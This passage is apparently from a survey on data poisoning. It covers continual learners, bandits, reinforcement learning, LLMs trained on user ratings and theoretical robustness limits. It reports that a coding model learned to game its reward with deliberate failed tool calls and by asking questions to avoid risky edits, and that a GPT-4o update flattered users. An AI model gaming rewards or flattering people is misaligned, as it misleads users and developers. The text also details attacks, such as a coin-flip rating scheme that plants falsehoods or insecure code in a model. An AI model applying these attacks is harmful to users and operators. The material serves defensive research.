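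*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* describes a much simpler attack. The experimenters divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and blurred every training image of one class in the third task. That changed 10% of the training images. Final accuracy fell from 60.5% to 46.0%, with large losses on both earlier and later tasks:

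| Classes learned | Continual learner, clean data | Continual learner, poisoned | Trained on all classes together, clean data | Trained on all classes together, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poisoned task | 62.3% | 43.8% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| After the poisoned task | 63.9% | 50.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

A clean test set would have revealed the attack. But the defender usually makes a held-out set by splitting the new task's data, so the held-out images contain the same blur and accuracy on them looks reasonable.

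In a similar test on CIFAR-100, the attack was much weaker when the attacker corrupted 80% of the images in the affected classes instead of all of them. Storing 2,000 clean examples from earlier tasks also removed nearly all the damage to other tasks, although a real attacker might have poisoned the stored examples too.

Because accuracy can mislead, the same experimenters also saved the model before each task and compared its internal activations before and after training. Poison made the difference grow faster from layer to layer. They set an alarm threshold using one early task that they assumed was clean, and restored the saved model whenever a later task exceeded it. With the best threshold, the test caught 85% of tasks in which every class was corrupted and 70% of those in which only half the classes were. It wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. If one task in a hundred were poisoned,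 about three quarters of the alarms would be false at the 70% detection rate, and after each false alarm the learner would lose what it had learned from a clean task.

Rollback may also leave earlier damage in place. In Pang and colleagues' accumulative attack, for example, undoing the final update would restore accuracy but leave the model just as vulnerable.

### Comparing neighbouring tasks

A large change in the parameters is an ambiguous warning. The latest task may be poisoned, or it may be an honest task correcting the effects of earlier poison. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification resolves this by comparing the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of the older model. In the one-parameter example with a constant c, the score amounts to

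|(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − c(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂)| / (1 − c),

which is the difference between the values that the two tasks supplied.

If c = 0.5 and undetected poison has left the model at −2, the next two honest tasks, which each supply the value 2, move the model to 0 and then to 1. These changes are large, but the score for the second is |1 − 0.5 × 2|/0.5 = 0 because the tasks agree. If the model is instead stable at 2 and a poisoned task supplies −4, the model moves to −1 and the score is 6.

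When the score is unusually high, the learner discards both tasks because it cannot determine which one was poisoned. A run of tasks with the same poison would raise the score only at the beginning and end of the run.

Hu and Duan proved a guarantee for linear regression in which all honest tasks share the same true parameters. If K of T tasks are poisoned, the squared error is at most proportional to K²/T. To avoid false alarms over a long stream, the detection threshold has to grow with √T, so each undetected poisoned task can shift its data by about √T. A penalty that grows as tasks accumulate makes the model behave like an average over all of them, so K undetected shifts move it by about K√T/T = K/√T, which gives a squared error of K²/T. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks therefore requires four times as many tasks overall for the same guarantee.

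In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided into 100 tasks, the method detected all ten poisoned tasks and kept accuracy close to that of an unattacked learner. On CIFAR-100, accuracy alone did not clearly reveal the attack. However, the attack was crude, adding 10 to every feature of every image in a poisoned task. The results do not show how the method would handle a subtler attack.

### When every task may be poisoned

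Rollback is useless if nearly every task contains poison, because the learner would discard everything. Hu and Duan showed that a defence is still possible if the poison has limited size and averages to zero, so that it adds noise without shifting the data. (If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to T, even averaging over all T tasks cannot remove it.)

An attacker will add label noise where it moves the parameters most. In linear regression, this is a direction in which the inputs vary little, where a small change in the labels changes the fit a lot. Let G be the sum of squared inputs in one direction, M the variance of the attacker's noise, and m the fraction of the way the learner moves towards the new task's best fit. The noise then adds a variance of m²M/G to the parameter in that direction.

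Suppose G is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. If m is 0.5 in both, the noise adds 0.0025M in the first direction and 0.25M in the second, so the attacker will choose the second. If the learner lowers m to 0.05 there, the noise adds 0.0025M in either direction, and the most the attacker can add falls by a factor of 100. But the learner also takes in honest information more slowly in that direction. Hu and Duan's defence balances these two effects by adjusting the penalty in each direction after every task.

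On CIFAR-100, with every task open to attack, this defence learned faster and lost less accuracy than a standard penalty. A learner that stored old examples instead of using a penalty did significantly worse than the penalty-based methods, although it had done better than the standard penalty when only ten tasks were poisoned. Whether to store examples or use a penalty therefore depends on how often the operator expects poisoned data.

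## How cheaply can a system that learns from feedback be steered?

Some systems gather their own data by acting, whereas the online learners described so far take whatever examples the stream supplies. A website that picks an advertisement for each visitor can record whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. This is an example of a bandit problem. In each round, the learner chooses one of several options whose average rewards it does not know, and sees only the chosen option's reward. Its regret is the total reward it gives up by not always choosing the best option.

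The learner has to try every option a few times to find the best, but it earns less reward each time it tries a poor one. Good algorithms therefore explore less and less, and their regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. This also makes them easy to attack, because once an option looks bad, the learner seldom tries it again and the attacker seldom has to falsify its reward.

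### Hiding the best option

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees the learner's choice and the true reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker tries to make the learner choose a target option, which is not the best one, almost every time. One of the algorithms attacked is ε-greedy, which chooses at random with a probability that shrinks over time, and otherwise chooses the option with the highest average reward so far. The attacker changes rewards only when the learner chooses an option other than the target, lowering them just enough to keep that option's average below the target's.

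Suppose two options pay 0.9 and 0.5 on average, and the learner explores at random with probability 10/t in round t. The attacker favours the worse option and keeps the apparent average of the better one at 0.4. Over a million rounds, the learner explores the better option about

½ × 10 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 69 times.

(This is a slight overestimate, because the formula gives probabilities above 1 in the first few rounds.) Each time, the attacker subtracts about 0.5, or about 35 units of reward in total. The learner chooses the worse option in nearly all the other rounds and loses about 400,000 units. Over a billion rounds, the attacker's total would rise only to about 52. Raising the worse option's reward from 0.5 to 1 would have the same effect on the learner, but the attacker would have to add reward in almost every round, or about 500,000 units over a million rounds.

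Jun and colleagues' attacker does not know the true averages, so it adds a safety margin in case the favoured option's average falls later. The margin shrinks as the learner tries that option more often. The total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards still grows only in proportion to log T.

The second victim, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), chooses the option with the highest sum of average reward and an uncertainty bonus, 3σ√(ln t / n), where t is the current round, n is the number of times it has tried the option and σ measures how much rewards vary. If the attacker keeps an unwanted option's average at least Δ below the favoured one's, UCB returns to it only while its bonus exceeds Δ. Over T rounds, this limits n to roughly 9σ² ln T / Δ². With σ = 0.1 and ten million rounds, the limit is about 145 tries for Δ = 0.1 and about 9 for Δ = 0.4. Changing rewards by more at the start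 therefore leaves the attacker far fewer to change later. An attacker who knows T in advance can use this to reduce the total change to the order of √(log T). Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, also gave an attack that needs a total change of this order and proved that no attacker can do much better.

In simulations with two options, the ε-greedy learner chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without an attack. The UCB learner chose the worse option in all but two of ten million rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without one.

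These results assume that the attacker can subtract any amount from any reward. If the reward is a click, the attacker can only erase real clicks or add fake ones, and erasing other options' clicks cannot promote an option that nobody clicks on. The attacker also needs access to every reward, for example by controlling the software that matches clicks to the advertisements shown.

### Fake visitors and robust learners

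A fraudster who only operates fake visitors is weaker. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the example of a bot that keeps making searches that bring up a certain advertisement and never clicks on it, so that a competitor's advertisement looks better. The bot cannot alter the clicks of real visitors. In the example above, with clicks as rewards, bots that always click on the worse option and never on the better one must make up a share ρ of the traffic such that

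0.9(1 − ρ) < 0.5(1 − ρ) + ρ,

which means more than 29%.

An attack needs far fewer bot visits if they all come at the start. If bots make only the first 100 visits, the better option ends up with about 16 tries and no clicks. The learner then explores so rarely that honest visitors don't correct the mistake until roughly round 6,600. Algorithms that permanently discard an option once it looks worse than another would never recover.

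Lykouris and colleagues designed an algorithm to withstand such attacks. In their model, the attacker may change the reward of every option in each round, but must do so before the learner draws its choice. The total corruption C is the sum of each round's largest change to any option. Their algorithm runs several copies of one that discards options, and picks a copy at random in each round. A copy that runs in 1% of rounds receives, on average, 1% of the corruption. It learns slowly but is hard to mislead, and when it discards an option, the faster copies must discard it too. With N options, the regret is at most about NC times what it would be without an attack.

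*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced that multiplication with an addition, so the regret is the ordinary amount plus a term proportional to NC. The algorithm divides the rounds into longer and longer epochs. In each epoch, it tries each option a number of times proportional to 1/(gap)², where the gap is how far the option seemed to lag behind the best one in the previous epoch. An option that seemed 0.5 behind gets 4 tries for every 100 given to one that seemed 0.1 behind. The algorithm never drops an option completely, and it ignores data from before the previous epoch, so a false reward loses its influence.

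Neither algorithm needs to know C in advance, but the constants in the second guarantee are large. With two options, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the learner has to try each option about 10,600 times in the first epoch alone.

### Why both results hold

Jun and colleagues showed that a tiny amount of corruption can ruin a bandit learner, while Lykouris and Gupta and their colleagues proved that the damage need only grow in proportion to the corruption. The attackers in these papers act at different times. Jun and colleagues' attacker sees the learner's choice first and changes the reward only when the learner tries an option the attacker doesn't want, which happens about 69 times in the example. An attacker who must act before the choice has to lower the better option's reward in all million rounds, in case the learner picks it. That takes about 500,000 units of corruption,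 so a regret of 400,000 does not contradict a guarantee that regret grows at most in proportion to the total corruption, C.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, explain that robust algorithms had relied on choosing at random, which does not help against an attacker who can see each choice. The better a learner performs on honest data, the less such an attacker has to change to mislead it. Suppose two options give average rewards of 0.4 and 0.5. A good learner tries the first option only a few dozen times in a million rounds. If the first option's true average is 0.9 but an attacker makes it look like 0.4 on those few tries, the learner sees the same data as before and behaves in the same way. In general, if an algorithm's regret without an attack is R, an attacker who sees each choice can make the regret grow in proportion to the number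 of rounds by changing the rewards by a total proportional to R.

Operators can still defend themselves if they can bound the attacker's budget C. The learner then adds C/n to its margin of error for an option it has tried n times. For example, an attacker with a budget of 35 can shift the average of 350 tries by at most 0.1, which cannot hide a true gap of 0.4. Wang, Zuo and colleagues proved that the extra regret is proportional to NC, and that no algorithm can do better in general.

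If the budget is unknown, regret has to be higher even when nobody attacks. One of their algorithms has regret of order √(NT) + NC². Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret without an attack is about 1,400 in the million-round example, instead of a few dozen, but an attacker needs a budget of about 700 to ruin the learner.

Some bandit algorithms keep regret low for any sequence of rewards, even one chosen by an adversary. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proved that attackers can steer these too, with total changes to the rewards that grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The algorithms' guarantees apply to the rewards they observe, and the attacker's preferred option is the best one under the poisoned rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) extends the defences to learners that describe each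 option by a list of features, when true rewards change over time and the attacker sees each choice before acting.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects which situation, or state, the learner faces next. The learner looks for a policy that earns a high reward over time. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, studied an attacker who wants the learner to adopt a particular policy.

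With 100 states and two actions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, too many to compare with the goal policy one by one. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to consider only the 100 policies that differ from it in a single state. If the goal policy beats each of these by a chosen margin, it beats all the others by at least that margin too. For each unwanted action, the attacker can subtract

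(average reward gained by switching to the action + margin) / (share of time the learner would then spend in that state).

If switching to a different action in one state would raise the learner's average reward by 0.05, and the learner would then spend 20% of its time in that state, the attacker lowers the action's reward there by 0.3. This reduces the average reward from switching by 0.06, which makes the switch worse than not switching by the required margin of 0.01.

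As in the bandit attack, the attacker leaves the rewards for the goal policy's actions unchanged. A learner with low regret gradually stops taking other actions, so the attacker's average change to the rewards per step falls towards zero. Changing the goal policy's rewards as well allows smaller changes, but the attacker then has to keep making them after the learner has adopted the policy. This approach suits a victim that plans once from a fixed description of its environment better.

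An attacker can also change where actions lead. In inventory management, for example, someone who manipulates demand changes how quickly stock runs down. This kind of attack is not always possible, because if every state and action gives the same reward, changing what follows an action cannot make one policy better than another. In a test with four states, an attack on rewards always had a solution, but Rakhsha and colleagues could not achieve margins above 0.85 by altering transitions. Both kinds of attack steered a standard learning algorithm without using knowledge of how it worked.

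Rakhsha and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the true rewards and transitions. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) dropped this assumption. In its setting, many learners take turns in the same environment, and the attacker can learn about the environment by watching them. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that attacks were much more efficient when the changes to the reward depended on the learner's progress as well as the current state and action.

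Some problems resist reward poisoning whatever algorithm the learner uses. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) identifies which ones do within a common class where rewards are weighted sums of features. For example, if the features of the attacker's favoured action lie exactly halfway between those of two other actions, its estimated reward is always the average of theirs, so it can never be the single best. By contrast, Rakhsha and colleagues' attack always has a solution because it can change the reward of each action in each state separately.

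The attacks that change the least may also be the easiest to notice. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an attacker who makes the smallest change that puts their preferred policy ahead by a fixed margin. Policies that were better before the attack then typically trail it by exactly that margin, and a defender could look for this pattern.

### Language models trained on ratings

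Chat services let users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some developers train on the ratings, including OpenAI, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A malicious user resembles Jun and colleagues' attacker, because both see the model's answer before giving feedback. But the user can only rate answers the model produces, and it will rarely produce the falsehood the user wants to promote.

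*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack that uses only prompts and ratings. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and to reply with a true sentence if it lands heads and a false one if it lands tails. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up to the false sentence and a thumbs-down to the true one. When the developer trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to repeat the falsehood to other people, even when they don't mention a coin.

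The coin matters because training on a rating changes the model little if it was already almost certain to give the rated answer. Suppose the model gives the false sentence with probability p. The attacker can then reward it in a fraction p of attempts, and each reward raises its probability roughly in proportion to 1 − p. The average increase is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = ½. Models followed the instruction fairly well. GPT-5 gave the false sentence 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47%, and the less capable Zephyr-7B 68%.

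Hillel and colleagues then trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. In one test, they tried to get the model to answer as if an invented animal, the "wag", were real. In others, they promoted false financial news and code that skips a security check on internet connections. Multiple-choice questions offered one true and one false answer.

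| Test | Poisoned answers before | Poisoned answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, multiple choice, coin flip only | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animal, multiple choice, coin flip followed by the question | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 34% | 81% |

The model also used the insecure code in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of overall ability would not have revealed the poisoning.

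Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and does not counteract them. The success of Souly and colleagues' backdoors likewise depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

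The attack was much weaker when users asked open questions, as they normally do. Training on up to 5,000 examples, with as many as 40% poisoned, did not make the model state the false facts in its answers. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it stated them in 16% of answers. The model was able to learn the falsehoods, because it repeated them in 93% of open answers when the experimenters put the question and false answer directly into the training data. But what it learned from the coin-flip prompts mostly did not carry over to open questions. The insecure code probably carried over more easily because the model already knew how to write it and only had to become more likely to do so.

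The results above used KTO, which learns from ratings of single answers. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the rates were 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers. This effect is much smaller than KTO's, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

One person could easily submit 200 ratings, so the experiment supports the claim that a single user can change what a model tells everyone. However, the experimenters assembled the ratings themselves and trained two small open models rather than testing a live service, and they did not use the filters that a commercial developer might apply.

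No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, but related experiments show a similar gap between the answers a model learns to prefer and the answers it writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs were written to teach models to express a negative view of AI when a prompt touched on certain subjects. The models learned to prefer the poisoned answer in nearly all the training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts.

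Attackers who can supply the training pairs do much better. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 2% of the pairs used to train models that answer questions about images, to make the models give misleading answers about how healthy junk food is. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on one model, 87% on a larger version and 48.5% on a third. Someone who can only flip the labels on existing pairs has less control. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that a preference between two answers affects the final model less directly and less predictably than a numerical reward affects a bandit.

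Developers can avoid poisoned preference labels on tasks with checkable answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule scores the model's answers, as in much training on mathematics, there are no preference labels to poison. Fixed rules can't measure whether a conversation was helpful, so developers still collect ratings for that.

### Products that learn from their users

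Some products now learn from users' behaviour within hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggested edits to programmers and handled more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model learns to show suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

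A saboteur could reject good suggestions until the model stopped making them. Suppose honest users accept 40% of the suggestions for a particular software library. To bring the acceptance rate below 25%, fake users would have to reject more than 600 suggestions for every 1,000 shown to honest users. That could take a huge number of fake requests for a popular library, but just over 600 a day would be enough for one with 1,000 honest requests a day. This assumes that the model learns about each library separately. In practice, what it learns about similar code would probably weaken the attack or spread its effects.

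*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same approach for a model that carries out whole programming tasks, with a new version as often as every five hours. The developers ran a set of tests before each release. Even without an attacker, the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward. The system originally discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so the model learned to make such calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The developers noticed the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code.

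Honest ratings can also make a model behave worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which weakened the main reward signal. The new version had done well in most tests and in a small user trial, but the company had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

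Another chatbot team decided against training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on these ratings predicted higher ratings for flattery. The team used the model's predictions only to help rank candidate answers. This limits what an attacker can gain from false ratings, because other scores also affect which answers the team uses.

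Operators can also inspect the ratings before training on them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for ratings that arrive at regular intervals, and for sudden jumps such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings from one region. These checks are better suited to catching large automated campaigns than an attacker who spreads 200 ratings over several weeks. A filter for prompts that dictate the model's answer would be a more direct defence against the coin-flip attack, but it would have to recognise the general pattern, since Hillel and colleagues' attack worked with several different wordings.

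## How much corrupted data can a learner withstand?

Some poisoning defeats every learner because the poisoned data fit two different rules equally well. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, used this fact to prove a limit on the share of poison that a learner can tolerate. In their model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, each training example is clean with probability 1 − ρ. Otherwise, an attacker who knows the true rule and the learner's internal state supplies any example they like. The learner has to find a rule whose error rate on clean inputs is below ε.

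### Two truths behind the same data

A simplified version of the proof uses a spam filter. Suppose that newsletters make up a share ε of honest email, and the learner has to choose between two rules that differ only in whether newsletters are spam. If they are spam, honest newsletters with the label "spam" make up (1 − ρ)ε of the training data. The attacker uses the whole share ρ for newsletters with the label "legitimate". If newsletters are really legitimate, the attacker labels theirs "spam" instead. The training data look the same in both cases when

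ρ = (1 − ρ)ε, which gives ρ = ε/(1 + ε).

An attacker who controls 9.1% of the training data can prevent a learner from guaranteeing an error below 10%. For example, in a set of 1,100 training emails, 1,000 are honest, including 100 newsletters, and the attacker adds 100 matching newsletters with the opposite label. The learner can't tell which labels are honest, and whichever one it chooses for newsletters, it will get 10% of honest email wrong if the other is correct. Collecting more data from the same source doesn't help, because the attacker's share stays the same. An attacker with a larger share can run the same attack and use the surplus to send ordinary honest examples.

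Learners can get close to this limit. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, notes that with enough data, a learner can reach it simply by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. But the amount of data needed rises steeply near the limit. If the poisoned share is Δ below the limit, a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² examples, according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*. For ε = 10% and ignoring constants, that is 1,000 examples at one percentage point below the limit and 100,000 at a tenth of a point.

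Random label errors do far less harm than an attacker who concentrates all the corruption on newsletters. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had already shown that learners can cope with random label errors at any rate below 50%. If 9.1% of all labels were wrong at random, about 9 of every 100 newsletters would be mislabeled, and the majority would still be right.

Learners that see only positive examples are even more fragile. Suppose the true rule requires one feature out of n, and the learner must identify it. Honest examples occasionally lack each of the other n − 1 features, and the attacker adds examples that lack the required one equally often. Kearns and Li proved that the poisoned share must stay below ε/(n − 1), or 0.1% for 101 features and an error ε of 10%. Anomaly detectors that train only on normal data have a similar weakness.

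### Choosing which examples to replace

Kearns and Li's attacker can replace only a randomly chosen set of examples. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) studies an attacker who sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to replace. This attacker can remove honest evidence as well as add false evidence. In a set of 1,000 emails with 100 newsletters, relabelling 50 of the newsletters leaves 50 with each label, so the learner cannot tell which label is correct. In general, an attacker who controls a fraction ρ of the data can force an error of 2ρ, so a learner that must guarantee 10% error can tolerate only 5% poison.

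Both limits assume that the learner commits to one answer for each input. A learner that flips a coin for every newsletter gets half of them wrong whichever rule is true, so its error in the example is 5% instead of 10%. Blanc proved that randomised rules can achieve this halving in general against Kearns and Li's attacker. Against an attacker who chooses what to replace, the best possible error falls from 2ρ to 1.5ρ, or to ρ if the learner knows how often each input occurs in honest data. For a guaranteed error of 10%, the largest tolerable shares of poison are:

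| What the attacker can do | Learner with fixed answers | Learner with randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replace examples that chance selects | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Choose which examples to replace | 5% | 6.7%, or 10% if the learner knows the honest inputs' frequencies |
| Choose which labels to change | 5% | 10% |

Blanc describes a conversion from *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) that helps to explain the figure of 1.5ρ. It takes a learner with error e when the replaced examples are picked at random, and turns it into one with error of about e(1 − ρ) + ρ when the attacker picks them. The added ρ can be read as the error that comes from losing the honest examples the attacker removes. Substituting Blanc's best value for e, ½ρ/(1 − ρ), gives 1.5ρ. A trusted sample of unlabelled inputs helps because the learner can notice when the attacker has made some kinds of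 input rarer or more common.

The advantage of randomising depends on the same input, such as a newsletter, appearing many times. If no input is common, a learner can flip a coin once for each possible input, reuse that answer whenever the input appears, and have almost the same error as a randomised rule.

### Attacks on one known test point

All these attackers try to raise the average error. An attacker who knows which input the model will be tested on can do more with the same budget. The size of this advantage depends on the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above a cut-off, no below it" have d = 1, because they can give a single input either label but can never label the lower of two inputs "yes" and the higher "no". Linear classifiers with nine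 features and an offset have d = 10.

Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that if some rule in the set is perfect, the best achievable error is of the order of dρ. For example, suppose the rules can label ten inputs in any way, and nine of those inputs are rare, each making up 0.1% of the data. An attacker who can change 0.1% of the training data can relabel roughly all the examples of whichever rare input is about to be tested. The learner cannot distinguish the result from an honest dataset in which that input has the opposite label. If it fits the data, it fails whenever the test input is rare, which is 0.9% of the time. An attacker who did not know the test input could relabel only one of the nine and would cause an error of 0.1%.

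An attacker can do more damage when no rule is perfect, because honest data then contain conflicting labels and a few more are hard to notice. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the attacker can then raise the learner's error above the best rule's by an amount on the order of √(dρ). With d = 10 and ρ = 0.1%, dρ is 1% and √(dρ) is 10%, but these figures show only how the error scales. With the paper's constants, the proven minimum increase is 0.3% and the proven maximum is above 100%, so the maximum is uninformative in this example.

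The square root comes from a guessing game in which a learner sees many tosses of a biased coin and predicts one more. The attacker knows how that toss will land and can alter a share ρ of the others. Suppose ρ = 1%. A good learner must nearly always predict heads if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and nearly always tails if it lands heads 40% of the time. Between those two points, its probability of predicting heads must rise from about 0 to about 1, an average of 5 percentage points for every 1-point increase in the share of heads. By altering 1% of the tosses, the attacker can therefore lower the chance of a correct prediction by about 5 points for some coins. For general ρ, the same calculation gives ½√ρ. With d coins, the attacker alters only tosses of the coin to be tested. These make up 1/d of the data, so the attacker can alter a share dρ of them, and dρ replaces ρ in the formula.

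### Why randomness helps

A learner that always predicts the majority result does much worse. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads usually falls within about 100 of 5,000. An attacker who changes 150 tosses, or 1.5%, can produce the wrong majority more than 99% of the time. Hanneke and colleagues showed that when no rule is perfect, an attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100% by poisoning a share of the training data that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

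A randomised learner can instead take a majority vote over a small random sample. If 1% of the tosses are poisoned, a sample of 101 contains about one poisoned toss. Changing one head to a tail reverses the vote only if there were exactly 51 heads, which happens about 8% of the time with a fair coin.

For a finite set of m rules, Chornomaz and colleagues' learner picks each rule with probability proportional to

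exp(−t × training error), where t = √(ln m / ρ).

With 1,000 rules and ρ = 0.1%, t is about 83. The attacker can change each rule's training error by at most 0.001, which changes the probability of choosing it by at most about 18%. However, the learner sometimes picks a worse rule, which adds at most 8.3 percentage points to its average training error. A larger t would reduce this added error but make the choice easier to manipulate.

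The learner doesn't need to keep its random numbers secret. It can draw a random number r between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" if r is below the probability of "yes" that it calculated from the data. An attacker who knows r can change the answer only if r falls in the narrow range between the probability calculated from clean data and the one calculated from poisoned data.

### What changes for online learners

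Kearns and Li's limit also applies to streams, because the attacker in the proof sends the same misleading example at every opportunity and doesn't need future data. An online learner can keep changing its predictions about newsletters, but each prediction is wrong under one of the two rules. Its error rates under the two rules therefore add up to at least ε, so at least one of them is ε/2 or more. With 9.1% poison, the learner gets at least 5% of honest inputs wrong for as long as the attack continues. Learners can get fairly close to this limit. On the easiest stream in Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's study of filters, the same share of poison could cause errors on at most 10% of honest inputs.

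Online learners can also decline to answer, an option that these limits leave out. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied learners that may abstain when the attacker can insert any inputs but cannot falsify their labels. Suppose the true rule is a cut-off on a line. A learner that must always answer has some cut-off of its own, and the attacker can keep submitting inputs between it and the true one. The learner gets all of these inputs wrong, even though their labels are correct.

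A more careful learner answers only when every cut-off that fits the data so far gives the same answer. It never makes a mistake, and the attacker's correctly labelled inputs can only narrow the gap where it abstains. After n honest examples, the next honest input falls in the gap with probability at most 2/(n + 1), because it would have to be closer to the true cut-off than every earlier example on its side. Over a million honest inputs, the learner abstains fewer than 30 times on average. With more flexible rules, the region where the learner abstains can shrink much more slowly.

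### Certificates for particular models

The limits above concern the worst case over many possible problems. A certificate instead applies to one dataset and proves that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction, or lower accuracy by more than a stated amount.

The most direct way to obtain one is to train a separate model on each part of a fixed dataset and have the models vote. Changing one example then affects at most one vote, as long as the example stays in the same part. Wang and Feizi's defence for streams also uses voting, but with a model for each period of time.

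The weakness of voting is that each model is trained on little data. Splitting 250,000 examples into parts of 1,000 gives 250 models, and even a unanimous vote is safe against at most 124 changes, or 0.05% of the data. Smaller parts would raise this limit but make the models less accurate. The certificate also applies only to the group of models, not to a single model trained on all the data.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, certified single models trained in the ordinary way. They wrote the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final test as one optimisation problem. Some of its variables can only be 0 or 1, including those that mark whether the attacker has changed each example. The number of changed examples can be no more than the budget K. The solver tracks the most harmful attack found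 so far and a proven upper limit on the harm. When that attack's harm equals the limit, the worst attack is known exactly. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

This method is practical only for very small problems. All the victims were single-layer linear models. With 100 training points, the software could prove within an hour which attack was worst only if the attacker flipped at most five labels. Going from five labels to six raises the number of possible combinations from about 75 million to about 1.2 billion. The method still improved on earlier ones, which estimate a range for each parameter after every training step. In the same experiments, those ranges grew so wide that the earlier methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%. Each of Sosnin and colleagues' certificates holds for one set of starting parameters and one order of the data, so a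 different random start would need a new certificate.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and misclassifies a chosen test point. This number does not depend on the training method. They proved that finding it is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently, so they calculated a lower and an upper bound instead.

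The lower bound comes from splitting the data into small parts, solving the problem exactly for each part, and adding up the results. This total can't exceed the true value, because a classifier that works for the whole dataset also works for every part. The upper bound comes from training a classifier on the data plus many copies of the test point with the wrong label, then counting the original examples it gets wrong. Those are the examples whose labels an attacker could flip.

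On 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training labels. In one case, flipping two of 1,404 labels was enough for a linear classifier to fit the data and classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. But training may not produce such a classifier. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels they had identified in the digit dataset, the trained classifiers gave the intended wrong answer only 17% of the time.

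The lower bounds were often close to zero. For a set of 80,136 census records, the lower bound averaged 87 flips and the upper bound 2,542. The definition also requires the classifier to fit every poisoned label. When no straight boundary separates the classes, the count therefore includes labels that the classifier would get wrong without any attack. An attack on a learner that tolerates training errors might thus succeed with fewer flips than the lower bound.

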